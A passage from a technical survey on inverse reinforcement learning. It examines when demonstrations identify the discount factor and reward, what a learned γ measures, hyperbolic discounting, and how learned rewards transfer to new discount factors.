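Many methods assume that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. This makes the reward simpler but does nothing to identify γ. If the reward is the same for every action in a state, then for any two actions a and b

λ[log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)] = γ Σ [P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,b)] V(s′), summing over next states s′

Here γ appears only as a multiplier of V, so halving γ and doubling V leaves the right side unchanged. A different state-only reward then produces the new values. Every γ strictly between 0 and 1 therefore fits, as at the fork.

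A similar problem arises if a goal changes how pleasant certain places are. Suppose the walker enjoys standing near a bakery on lunch days but not on letter days, whichever way he goes next. The two-goal equation then gains an unknown term for each state, which can absorb D(s). The rest of the equation depends only on the product of γ and D, so it no longer identifies γ.

A state-only reward is more useful when γ is already known. If the actions lead to sufficiently different places, the equation above determines V and therefore the reward, each up to a constant. An analyst could therefore use a pair of goals to find γ and the state-only assumption to remove the shaping ambiguity. This would not work in the street example, because the reward for leaving B depends on the direction.

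### Sparse and low-rank rewards

For tasks of fixed length, one method in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* looks for a reward that explains the policy and changes as few times as possible. It works backwards from the last step, extending each period of constant reward for as long as a single reward can explain the policy. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay prove that this greedy search finds the minimum number of changes.

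On a grid of 25 cells, with 50 steps and five changes of reward, the method found all five changes when given either the exact policy or 8 million demonstrations. With 200,000 demonstrations, it found only 1.1 on average. The other method assumes that the rewards at different times are mixtures of a few unknown features, and looks for a low-rank solution, meaning one that needs few features. Both methods take γ as a known part of the environment.

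Assuming that the reward does not change over time could help to identify γ. Abbring and Daljord show that time can serve as the excluded variable in a task with a fixed end. As the end approaches, less future reward remains, while the reward for each action stays the same. If the analyst observes the last step and knows the reference action's reward, only a limited number of γ values can explain how behaviour changes.

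The analyst could therefore extend the fewest-changes method by running it at many values of γ and seeing which value needs the fewest changes of reward. Shehab and colleagues do not try this. It would be unreliable if the demonstrator's preferences changed during the task, because a wrong γ and a real change of preference can both make behaviour vary over time.

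## Several demonstrators with different planning horizons

An analyst can learn more by watching several people who want the same thing but differ in patience. Suppose a second walker at the fork values the café at 10 and the kiosk at 6, just as the first does, but has a γ of 0.5 instead of 0.9. With λ = 1, the first walker turns right on 87 per cent of days and the second on 32 per cent, so the gaps between their Q values are 1.89 and −0.75. If the analyst knows both discount factors, and knows that only lunch carries a reward, the café's value c and the kiosk's value k must satisfy

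0.729c − 0.9k = 1.89

0.225c − 0.5k = −0.75

The only solution is c = 10 and k = 6. The first walker's choices alone left these two rewards ambiguous even when γ was known.

### Two known discount factors

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result, for rewards that can depend on both state and action. A single soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to one free number per state. Adding a second policy, for the same reward but a different known γ, usually determines it up to a single constant added to every reward.

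To see why, recall the equation for one walker with a different γ on each errand. It also holds for two demonstrators who share a reward:

λ[log π₁(a|s) − log π₂(a|s)] = Σ P(s′|s,a) W(s′) − D(s), summing over next states s′

where W = γ₁V₁ − γ₂V₂ and D = V₁ − V₂. Comparing two actions in the same state removes D(s), so if the actions lead to sufficiently different states, the comparisons determine W up to a constant. The equation then gives D, and the first demonstrator's value function follows:

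V₁ = (W − γ₂D)/(γ₁ − γ₂)

Once V₁ is known, so is the reward.

The general condition applies to demonstrators with different discount factors or different transition probabilities. Only potential shaping changes the reward without changing a soft-optimal demonstrator's behaviour, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant if adding a constant is the only change that counts as shaping for both demonstrators. Cao and colleagues call a pair of decision problems that meets this condition value-distinguishing. Their theorem also covers the case where no single reward fits both demonstrators, which would show that an assumption was false.

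They warn that the equations may be badly conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. One cause is that the formula for V₁ divides by γ₁ − γ₂. With 1,000 observed lunch choices from each walker, the standard error of the café's value is about 0.5, but it would be about 3.1 if the second walker's γ were 0.85 instead of 0.5.

### Checking the condition

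*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into one that a computer can check. With n states, two demonstrators have 2n unknown values between them. The analyst puts the coefficients of the equations for these values into a matrix and computes its rank, which is the number of independent equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1, or 3n − 1 for three demonstrators.

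The test is simpler if both demonstrators act in the same environment. The analyst subtracts each action's transition matrix from that of a reference action, stacks the differences, and checks whether the resulting matrix has rank n − 1. The test does not depend on the values of the discount factors, provided that they differ.

Demonstrators with different discount factors do not always identify the reward up to a constant. If an agent on a chessboard must move one square up, down, left or right at each step, every move takes it from a black square to a white one or back, so an extra reward of 1 on every white square has no effect on its choices, whatever its discount factor. If the agent may also stand still, the extra reward affects its choices and the ambiguity disappears. In the 100-state grid that Rolland and colleagues used, the agent can stay in place by moving into a wall. They recovered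 the reward there up to a constant from two demonstrators with different discount factors, and also from two with the same γ of 0.9 but different amounts of random movement.

Some ambiguities remain however many demonstrators there are. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the demonstrator's actions. A walker who loves sunshine can't change the weather, so this preference may not affect any choice. In their model of a company's investment decisions, productivity varies in this way, and the rank was 552 when 799 was needed. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features made it exactly identifiable, with no free constant.

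An analyst who only wants to predict behaviour may need less. If there is one action that can be taken before or after any other action with the same result, demonstrators with two different discount factors are enough to predict how a demonstrator with any third one would behave in the same environment. On an unbounded grid, for example, going north then east leads to the same place as going east then north. Rolland and colleagues found that prediction also worked on a bounded grid, where the order can matter at the edges.

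*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no rank test with a measure of how much two environments differ, based on the angles between the sets of reward changes that each environment leaves undetected. The recovered reward transfers better to a new environment when the second of these angles is larger. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same angles to construct sets of test environments. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that adding demonstrators who differ in skill can greatly shrink the feasible set.

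### When the discount factors are unknown

If the analyst knows neither discount factor and the reward can depend on the action, any two unequal discount factors fit the demonstrations, as with two errands, so two demonstrators are not enough to identify them. The table shows four of the pairs that reproduce both walkers' choices at the fork.

| γ of first walker | γ of second walker | Value of café | Value of kiosk |
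|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 11.8 | 6.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 13.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | −12.8 | −9.5 |

In the last row, the second walker is more patient, and both walkers dislike both lunches. An analyst who knows that lunch is pleasant can rule out this row, but not the second or third.

Yao and colleagues describe their paper as the first to study this problem. They assume that several experts share one reward, which depends only on the state reached, but each has a different unknown γ. Their examples include doctors who differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator, and users of a health app who set goals for less than one year, one to two years, or longer.

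A rank test can check whether any reward fits a guessed set of discount factors. Once the guesses are fixed, the equations are linear in the shared reward and the experts' values. The analyst computes the rank of the coefficient matrix with and without the observed log-probabilities as an extra column. If the extra column raises the rank, the equations contradict each other and no reward fits. With K experts, n states and m actions, there are Knm equations but only (K + 1)n unknowns, so each additional expert makes a wrong guess easier to rule out.

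Yao and colleagues applied the test in three small simulated domains with three experts each. They tried every combination of discount factors from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and found a fitting reward only at the true combination. With two experts in the simplest domain, they found a fitting reward for every pair of unequal discount factors. About 40 per cent of these rewards transferred badly. A policy trained on any one of them lost, on average, more than half of the achievable value across 100 random variants of the task.

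The following argument for why a third demonstrator can help is new. The analyst can compute V₁ from demonstrators 1 and 2 or from demonstrators 1 and 3, and the two results must differ by the same constant in every state. If the actions lead to sufficiently different states, wrong discount factors can pass this check only if some weighted sum of V₁, V₂ and V₃ is the same in every state. With four or more states, that would usually happen only by coincidence.

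If the reward depends only on the state, two demonstrators who share it can be enough to identify both discount factors, and the reward up to a constant. Guessing g for a demonstrator whose true discount factor is γ gives a reward that differs from the true one by (γ/g − 1)V plus a constant, where V is that demonstrator's value function. Wrong guesses for both demonstrators can give the same reward only if V₁ is a multiple of V₂ plus a constant.

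These arguments fail when the demonstrators have too few informative choices. At the fork, each new walker adds one observed frequency but also one unknown γ, so a hundred walkers would leave the same ambiguity as two. The simplest domain of Yao and colleagues has a similar weakness, because the experts face a real choice in only one state. Other sets of three discount factors also satisfy its equations exactly, but they lie between the points of the 0.01 grid.

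The test also works only with exact policies. Estimated probabilities contain small errors that make almost any surplus equations inconsistent, so with real data the analyst has to measure how badly each guess fits and decide how much error to tolerate.

With a goal-conditioned reward, an analyst can apply the three-demonstrator argument to each goal separately. The reward and each person's patience can then vary with the goal in any way, as long as everyone pursuing the same goal has the same reward. The two-errand method of the previous section instead compares one person's behavior across goals and requires the reward along the way to be the same for each goal.

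### Why simple extensions of existing methods fail

The simplest domain also shows why the usual linear program goes wrong. The expert can go straight to a final prize of 10, with a 0.95 probability of success, or first stop at one of two places. One stop is worth 6 and is reached with probability 0.9, and the other is worth 7 and is reached with probability 0.6. Both stops lead to the prize on the next step, and an expert whose move fails can try again. An optimal expert goes straight to the prize if γ is below about 0.43, makes the stop worth 6 if γ is between 0.43 and 0.88, and makes the stop worth 7 if γ is higher.

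The obvious extension of Ng and Russell's method maximises the total gap in value between the experts' actions and the alternatives, and searches over the experts' discount factors as well. Yao and colleagues found that it gave the three experts discount factors of 0, 1 and 1, and rewarded only the final prize. At γ = 0, going straight to the prize beats the alternatives by a wide margin. At γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce the prize's value and every route eventually reaches it, so all three actions are equally good. The method allows such ties, and the first expert's large gap makes up for the other two experts' gaps of zero.

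The corrected version first finds the states and actions where each expert's choice can be strictly better than an alternative. It then maximises the smallest of those gaps instead of their sum, with a penalty on large rewards. A zero gap for any one expert now makes that minimum zero, so a good score requires a solution that distinguishes the experts.

Maximum-entropy methods fail for a different reason. With γ fixed, the feature-matching policy with the highest discounted entropy also maximises the discounted likelihood, but Yao and colleagues prove that this equivalence does not hold when γ is unknown. Even at the true reward and discount factors, lowering γ increases the discounted likelihood, for the reason given earlier, whereas raising γ increases the discounted entropy by giving later randomness more weight.

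This result does not count against the undiscounted joint likelihood described earlier, because with unlimited data the true pair maximises that likelihood, although other pairs may tie with it.

### Searching over the discount factors

To avoid these problems, Yao and colleagues separate the search for discount factors from the search for a reward. The maximum-entropy version works as follows:

1. Choose one discount factor for each expert.
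2. Holding these fixed, fit the shared reward by maximum likelihood.
3. Check whether the fitted policies match the experts' discounted features to within a tolerance. If they do, the score is the total discounted entropy. If not, the score is minus the size of the mismatch.
4. Use the scores so far to choose the next set of discount factors, and repeat from step 2.

The linear-programming version replaces steps 2 and 3 with the corrected linear program and its score. Both versions use Bayesian optimisation for step 4. It fits a statistical model that predicts the score of each untried set and the uncertainty of that prediction, then tries a promising set. In the simplest domain, the linear-programming version reached the best score within 100 trials and the maximum-entropy version within 50, whereas a full grid for three experts has about a million points.

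The linear-programming version estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1 in this domain. These estimates are in the right order, but 0.35 is outside the range of 0.43 to 0.88 in which the second expert's behaviour is optimal under the true reward. An optimal expert behaves the same way for every discount factor in such a range, so no method could recover a single true value from these demonstrations.

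Soft-optimal experts do respond to small changes in γ. The table compares the maximum-entropy version's estimates with the true values. In the big–small domain, experts choose between a small reward nearby and a large one further away. In the cliff domain, they weigh a large reward against the risk of falling.

| Domain | True discount factors | Learned discount factors |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest domain | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 |
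| Big–small | 0.1, 0.45, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 |
| Cliff | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 |

(Yao and colleagues also give the first true value for big–small as 0.) The estimates are again in the correct order, but none is below its true value and several are far above it. The tolerance in step 3 allows sets of discount factors that fit only approximately. Among those, sets with more discounted entropy, and therefore higher discount factors, score higher, which probably explains the upward bias.

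The learned rewards were still often good enough to transfer. The average error was 0.04 or less in every case except the maximum-entropy version in the simplest domain, where it was 0.21. All the demonstrators were simulated and shared a reward, as assumed, so the experiments could not show what happens when their rewards differ.

### Do patient and impatient people want the same things?

If the demonstrators' tastes differ, an analyst using these methods can mistake that for a difference in patience. Suppose the second walker at the fork has a γ of 0.9, like the first, but values lunch at the kiosk at 8.9 instead of 6. This walker would still turn right on 32 per cent of days. An analyst who knows the first walker's γ and rewards, and assumes the two share tastes, would conclude that the second has a γ of 0.5.

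Evidence from household finance suggests that patience varies with other preferences. *The Cross-Section of Household Preferences* (Calvet, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) estimated the preferences of Swedish households from their wealth and the share of it they held in risky assets. The median household discounted the future by 3.15 per cent a year, with a standard deviation across households of nearly 7 percentage points. Households that entered the sample with little wealth were more impatient, and also less willing to shift their spending over time when returns changed. These estimates also depend on an economic model, and they concern saving, not tasks like driving, but they give an analyst reason to doubt that people who differ in γ are otherwise alike.

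A recent follow-up, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), also relies on a shared reward. It fits one reward to 52 people crossing a simulated road and another to 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. It fixes γ at 0.99 and lets the planning depth vary instead. For each task, the method trains four policies, which add up the learned reward over different numbers of steps and use a learned estimate for later steps. Another network sets each policy's weight in each situation.

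On new episodes, this method's top prediction matched the participant's action 64.7 per cent of the time in the crossing task and 71.8 per cent in the highway task. A standard method with one policy and no limit on depth scored 54.9 and 62.9 per cent. Varying the depth therefore helped prediction, but Kim and colleagues did not compare their model with one that fitted a separate reward to each participant. A shared reward is more plausible in their tasks than in everyday life, because the experimenters gave everyone the same scoring rule, though a cautious participant may still mind a collision more than the scoring rule justifies.

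Enough demonstrators making varied choices can reveal that the assumption of a shared reward is false, since no single reward may then fit them all at any set of discount factors. But a good fit does not prove that the reward is shared, as the second walker shows. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person whose environment changes over time, which removes differences in taste between people. An experimenter could similarly vary one person's effective discount factor by ending the task at random after each step. If the task continues with probability 0.8, a person with a discount factor of γ should act as though it were 0.8γ. Three continuation probabilities would give three discount factors with known ratios and only one unknown, γ, provided that the person treats the risk of stopping like any other reason to discount.

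All of these results also assume that each person discounts by the same factor at every step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that earlier identifiability work, including the theorem of Cao and colleagues, makes the same assumption. No single γ describes someone who is impatient about the next few minutes but patient about next year, so these methods cannot recover one.

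## What a learned discount factor measures

A learned γ may not measure patience, even when the data and the analyst's assumptions determine its value. In the model, γ multiplies the value of the next state, so anything that reduces the influence of later rewards on the demonstrator's choices can lower the estimate.

The walker at the fork turns right on 87 per cent of days. An analyst who knows that lunch is worth 6 at the kiosk and 10 at the café, and that λ is 1, will estimate γ as 0.9. Suppose a delivery robot uses this estimate to help the walker, who is now sitting on a bench. The robot can bring the kiosk lunch in one minute or the café lunch in seven. Each step of the walk takes a minute, so the discounted values are 5.4 and 4.8, and the robot brings the kiosk lunch. Whether this is the better choice for the walker depends on why the estimate was 0.9.

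### Five explanations of one estimate

The walker may prefer to eat sooner. If so, a café lunch in seven minutes is worth less to them than a kiosk lunch in one, and the robot has chosen correctly.

The walker may instead give later rewards full weight but not always plan far enough ahead to consider them. Suppose the walker looks two steps ahead on 91 per cent of days and one step ahead on the rest. On the two-step days, the walker turns right 95 per cent of the time, but on the others the plan stops at the bridge and leaves out the café, so the walker almost never turns right. The overall rate is again 87 per cent. In this case, the robot should bring the café lunch, because it can plan seven minutes ahead for the walker.

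The estimate could also reflect interruptions. If the walker's office calls the walker back with probability 0.1 in each minute, the walker has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the kiosk and an 81 per cent chance of reaching the café. In that case, the robot should bring the kiosk lunch on a working day, when waiting risks missing lunch, and the café lunch on a Saturday.

The analyst's model may omit a penalty for time spent. A walker who does not discount at all, but finds walking unpleasant enough to subtract 1.11 per step, has the same gap of 1.89 between the two paths. On the bench, this walker has no steps to take, so the robot should bring the café lunch.

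Finally, the value of 0.9 may come from the analyst's method. An analyst who must also learn the rewards from only a few demonstrations may choose a low γ because it gives better predictions. The walker's own γ could be 0.99, which would make the two lunches worth 5.9 and 9.3. In that case, the robot should bring the café lunch.

### Discounting as a chance that the task ends

The explanation based on interruptions is exactly equivalent to discounting. Suppose the task continues after each step with probability p and otherwise moves to a final state where nothing more happens. With no discounting, the Bellman equation becomes

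Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + p Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) + (1 − p) × 0, summing over next states s′

This is the original equation with p in place of γ. The softmax formula is unchanged, so a soft-optimal demonstrator behaves identically in both cases until the task ends. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) expresses the same result using a hazard rate h, the risk of ending per unit of time. A known, constant hazard gives γ = exp(−h), so a γ of 0.9 corresponds to a hazard of about 0.105 per step.

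If the demonstrator prefers sooner rewards and an experimenter also ends the task at random, the learned discount factor is the demonstrator's personal discount factor multiplied by the probability that the task continues after each step. An analyst can separate the two by recording interruptions. If 4 per cent of steps end in an interruption, and the demonstrator knows this, an estimate of 0.9 implies a personal discount factor of 0.9/0.96, or about 0.94. Including the interruptions in the transition probabilities also separates the two factors.

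Death is unlikely to be the relevant hazard in everyday tasks. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) report in *Why wait?* that mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times smaller than those observed in people and animals. Other hazards include the reward spoiling and someone else taking it, as with Zheng's competing monkeys.

### When waiting changes the reward

Tannira and Bettencourt reduce the choice of when to collect a reward to one rule, which is to wait while the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate. Only the difference between the two rates matters, so slower growth has the same effect on the choice as faster discounting. If lunch loses a tenth of its value each minute as it cools, a walker who doesn't discount at all will behave as though γ were 0.9 per minute. A robot with an insulated box could take longer without losing as much value.

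Waiting can also be unpleasant in itself. In one of Tannira and Bettencourt's examples, a person discounts at a rate of 0.05 per unit of time, which corresponds to a γ of 0.95. The person also dreads a coming loss, which makes each unit of waiting as bad as 0.025 times the loss itself. At short delays, this lowers the effective discount rate for losses to 0.025, so an analyst who ignores dread would estimate γ as 0.98 for losses and 0.95 for gains. If the dread rises to 0.075, the effective rate is negative. The person wants to get the loss over with, and the estimated γ is 1.03, which is outside the allowed range. With goal-labelled demonstrations, γ could therefore seem to differ between pleasant and unpleasant goals even though the person has only one discount rate.

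### Why a shorter horizon can imitate better

When demonstrations are scarce, using a γ lower than the demonstrator's can give a policy closer to the demonstrator's. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) argue in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a lower γ, which shortens the horizon, reduces overfitting to the small sample by leaving fewer policies to choose from.

They consider an expert who always acts optimally for a true reward and discount factor γ₀. From N recorded state–action pairs, the analyst learns a reward and a discount factor γ̂, and computes the best policy for that pair. The loss is the largest amount of value, over all starting states, that this policy gives up compared with the expert's, judged by the true reward and γ₀. The main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most about

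2R/(1 − γ̂)² × √[log(n|Π|/δ)/(2N)] + R(γ₀ − γ̂)/[(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)]

Here R is the largest possible reward, n is the number of states, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ̂. The first term bounds the effect of errors in the learned reward and grows with γ̂. The second term bounds the loss from planning with too short a horizon and falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. A value of γ̂ between 0 and γ₀ can therefore minimize their sum.

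Xu and colleagues also argue that |Π| grows with γ̂, from a single policy at γ̂ = 0 to nearly all policies as γ̂ approaches 1. But there is a single policy at γ̂ = 0 only if, in each state, the same action has the highest immediate reward under every reward function considered. If that action can differ between reward functions, lowering γ̂ excludes no policies, because any policy is optimal even at γ̂ = 0 under a reward function that rewards the actions it takes.

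Another gap in the proof is that the theorem's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, whereas the appendix derives an error threshold that grows in proportion to √N. Even as stated, the bound is very loose. With 100 states, 100 recorded pairs, γ₀ = 0.99 and 95 per cent confidence, it never falls below about 99R, even if |Π| is 1, and no policy can lose more than 100R. The experiments are better evidence for the effect than the theorem is.

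### Choosing the horizon by cross-validation

Xu and colleagues select the reward and discount factor together:

1. Use 80 per cent of the recorded pairs for training and hold back the other 20 per cent.
2. Draw 20 values of γ at random between 0 and γ₀.
3. For each value, learn a reward from the training pairs and compute the best policy.
4. Keep the γ and reward whose policy disagrees with the expert in the fewest held-out states.

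They tested this on four simulated tasks, with ten random environments for each. Every task had nine actions and a 10 per cent chance of a random move.

| Task | States | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 100 | 1 at each of 4 goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 225 | 1 at each of 6 goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 100 | 3 or 1 at an object, depending on its outer colour |
| Objectworld-nonlinear | 100 | 1, −1 or 0, depending on the distances to objects of two colours |

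The experiments used a version of Ng and Russell's linear program, with γ₀ = 0.99, and a version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning that has a fixed number of steps instead of a discount factor. In the second, the expert's true horizon was 20 steps.

In every task, with both algorithms and at every amount of data, the policy closest to the expert's came from a horizon shorter than the true one. With limited data, the number of wrong actions generally fell as the horizon grew and then rose sharply. The best horizon was long when demonstrations were very scarce, because a long horizon helped extend the few observed actions to nearby states. It fell sharply as more data arrived, then gradually rose again.

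Cross-validation did almost as well as choosing γ with full knowledge of the expert's policy, and the policies learned with the γ it selected made fewer errors than those learned at γ₀. The search tried no values above γ₀, so the selected γ could not be higher, but this restriction does not explain the lower error. For the maximum-entropy tests, Xu and colleagues generated new demonstrations to match each horizon, so the results do not show how well the method would work on one fixed set of recordings. All the tests used simulated experts and measured how many actions matched the expert's, not how accurate the learned reward was.

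The expert's discount factor was 0.99 throughout the linear-programming tests, yet the best γ̂ changed with the number of demonstrations. A γ chosen because it predicts well can therefore be useful for imitation even if it doesn't measure the expert's patience.

### Testing whether γ is patience

To interpret γ as patience, an analyst needs evidence against the other explanations. If the value of both lunches doubles, a person who only discounts will wait the same number of extra minutes for the better one, while a person for whom each minute of waiting subtracts a fixed amount of value will wait twice as many. Showing the walker a map with the café marked could reveal a short look-ahead, since the map changes what the walker considers but not the value of the lunch. To check for statistical regularisation, the analyst can refit the model with more demonstrations and see whether γ moves in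 a consistent direction.

These checks matter even when people choose explicitly between sums of money. Tannira and Bettencourt describe measured discount rates as poorly identified and weakly predictive of behaviour outside the laboratory.

### Hyperbolic discounting

Many experiments suggest that people do not discount by the same factor at every step. The usual alternative is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1 per day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If the same payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. On day 30, the $100 is available immediately and the person prefers it instead. Exponential discounting never produces this reversal, because delaying both payments by the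 same amount multiplies both values by the same number.

A person who is unsure of the hazard rate can have the same preferences at the start. Fedus and colleagues recount Sozou's 1998 result that if the person's beliefs about the hazard rate follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the expected chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt). *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) extends the derivation to gamma distributions, which include the exponential as a special case.

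But someone who learns from experience would not reverse the choice. After 30 days without the feared event, the person has reason to believe the hazard is low, and k falls from 1 to 1/31. The $110 available a day later is then worth about $106.60, still more than $100. To distinguish this person from a hyperbolic discounter, an analyst would have to observe both the earlier plan and the choice on day 30.

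### Naive and sophisticated planners

A discount function alone does not determine what a person with changing preferences will do. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. If rewards t steps away are discounted by 1/(1 + kt) with k = 1, the plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining seems worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

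A naive planner joins the gym because it wrongly expects to follow its plan to exercise, but then goes home instead. A sophisticated planner foresees that it would go home, so it never joins. A resolute planner joins and exercises because it keeps to the preferences it had at the start. Under exponential discounting, all three would behave identically.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, build naive and sophisticated planners into an inference method. The expected value of an action at delay d is

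U(s,a,d) = r(s,a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of U(s′,a′,d + 1)

The planner chooses its actual action using the softmax formula with d = 0. When predicting its next action a′, a naive planner uses d + 1, as though its present preferences would last. A sophisticated planner uses d = 0, because that step will be the present when the planner reaches it.

In the main example, a naive agent takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. A sophisticated agent takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Given the agent's movements, the method computes a probability for each of many combinations of rewards, beliefs, planner type, k and noise.

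Evans and colleagues applied the method to three trips, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café, and it gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model that assumed fixed preferences inferred the opposite and treated the café trip as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café, which is within sampling error of an even split. In another experiment, 120 people first saw two trips that suggested a preference for the café, and they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for both the detour and the stop for doughnuts. Without that background, people more often suggested false beliefs or different tastes. The agent was fictional, so these judgments can show that an inference is plausible but not that it is correct.

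### What a hyperbolic demonstrator's behaviour leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour generally does not determine the reward well enough to plan with a different discount function, even when the analyst knows the demonstrator's discount function exactly. They assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, and model behaviour by applying the softmax formula to the Q values of naive, sophisticated and resolute planners. For naive and sophisticated planners, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when their Q values differ in each state by the same amount for every action. This condition generalises potential shaping, but the change in reward that satisfies it depends on the demonstrator's discount function.

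The main result applies to any such environment where actions affect the chance of reaching at least one non-final state. Let d(1) be the weight the demonstrator gives to a reward one step away. If d(1) differs from γ, for every true reward there is another reward that produces the same demonstrated behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ.

For example, suppose a person with k = 1 and λ = 1 reaches a fork, where they take the path to A with probability 0.8 and the path to B otherwise. The task ends one step after the choice. One reward that fits gives 1.386 for taking the path to A and nothing on arrival. Another gives 6.386 for taking the path and −10 on arrival. The person discounts the penalty by half, so the total is again 6.386 − 5 = 1.386. A machine planning with γ = 0.9 would choose A under the first reward but B under the second, where A is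 worth 6.386 − 9 = −2.61. With γ = 0.5, which matches d(1), it would choose A under both.

A related theorem shows that when discount functions agree at one step but differ later, the problem arises in at least one environment, though not necessarily in all.

The results also apply when the demonstrator and the machine both discount exponentially but at different rates, so the problem is not limited to hyperbolic discounting. If the machine uses the demonstrator's discount function and type of planning in the same environment, any reward that fits the demonstrations predicts the right behaviour. The results do not show how often an algorithm would select a misleading reward. Skalse and Abate leave to future work the case where the analyst assumes the wrong discount function.

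### Fitting one γ to a hyperbolic demonstrator

When the analyst wrongly assumes exponential discounting, the estimate of γ depends on how far away the rewards are. The table shows the γ that gives a single prize the same weight as hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.25.

| Steps to the prize | Hyperbolic weight | Matching γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.91 |
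| 100 | 0.04 | 0.97 |

The same person would seem impatient on short errands and patient on long ones. If the analyst estimated a separate γ for each goal, patience would seem to vary with the goal even though only the distance differed.

Combining choices over short and long delays does not solve the problem. Suppose this person can have a prize of 6 immediately or a prize of 10 in four steps, and λ is 1. The prizes are worth 6 and 5 to the person, who therefore waits for the larger one 27 per cent of the time. If the person must choose ten steps before the smaller prize becomes available, they choose the larger one 62 per cent of the time. If the prizes are known and the data contain equal numbers of choices at each timing, the best single γ is about 0.84. It predicts 28 and 46 per cent, which misses the reversal in preference, and no other single γ can reproduce it.

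A more flexible reward can hide the error. With γ fixed at 0.9, the analyst can fit both percentages exactly by adding a reward of 1.56 for taking the smaller prize when it is immediate and 0.31 for choosing the larger one in advance. The person's changing preferences then appear in the reward as a taste for taking small prizes immediately and committing to large ones in advance.

Simulations show similar distortions. In *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior*, Zatezalo (2023) applied the maximum-entropy algorithm to naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters on a 36-cell grid. Both biases considerably affected the learned reward.

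In an example by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. They compared a model of a noisy but otherwise optimal agent with one that also allowed hyperbolic discounting. After six days of waiting, the model without hyperbolic discounting gave a very high probability that finishing was worth less to Alice than the effort, while under the model that allowed it, this probability never became high.

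## What happens when the learned pair is used on a new task

A learned reward can reproduce every recorded choice and still lead to the wrong behaviour on another task. The part of the reward that the demonstrations leave undetermined has no effect on behaviour while the environment, the goal and γ stay the same, so testing on the original task cannot reveal errors in it. Those errors can affect behaviour once any of the three changes.

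### A reward learned at one discount factor and used at another

Suppose the demonstrator has the reward r, and the analyst knows the correct discount factor, γ₁. Behaviour reveals r only up to potential shaping, so the learned reward is

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + v(s) − γ₁E[v(s′)]

where v is an unknown function of the state and E[v(s′)] is its average over next states. An engineer now plans with r̂ at a different discount factor, γ₂. Subtracting and adding γ₂E[v(s′)] gives

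r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + (v(s) − γ₂E[v(s′)]) + (γ₂ − γ₁)E[v(s′)]

The middle part is potential shaping at γ₂, so it does not affect the machine's choices. The last part does not cancel, so planning at γ₂ in effect adds (γ₂ − γ₁)E[v(s′)] to the true reward at every step. With γ₁ = 0.9, γ₂ = 0.99 and v = 10, this adds 0.9 per step.

If v were 10 everywhere, every course of action would gain the same amount in a task that never ended, but most tasks with goals do end. Suppose the machine can either collect a prize of 20 immediately, which ends the task, or wander for no reward. If v is 10 in every ordinary state and 0 after the end, the learned reward is 30 for collecting the prize and 1 for each step of wandering. At γ = 0.9, wandering forever is worth 10, so the machine collects the prize. With the same learned reward at γ = 0.99, wandering forever is worth 100, so the machine never collects it.

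Engineers often have reasons to change γ. For example, they might raise it for a large maze. If the reward was learned, they would have to fit it again at the new γ.

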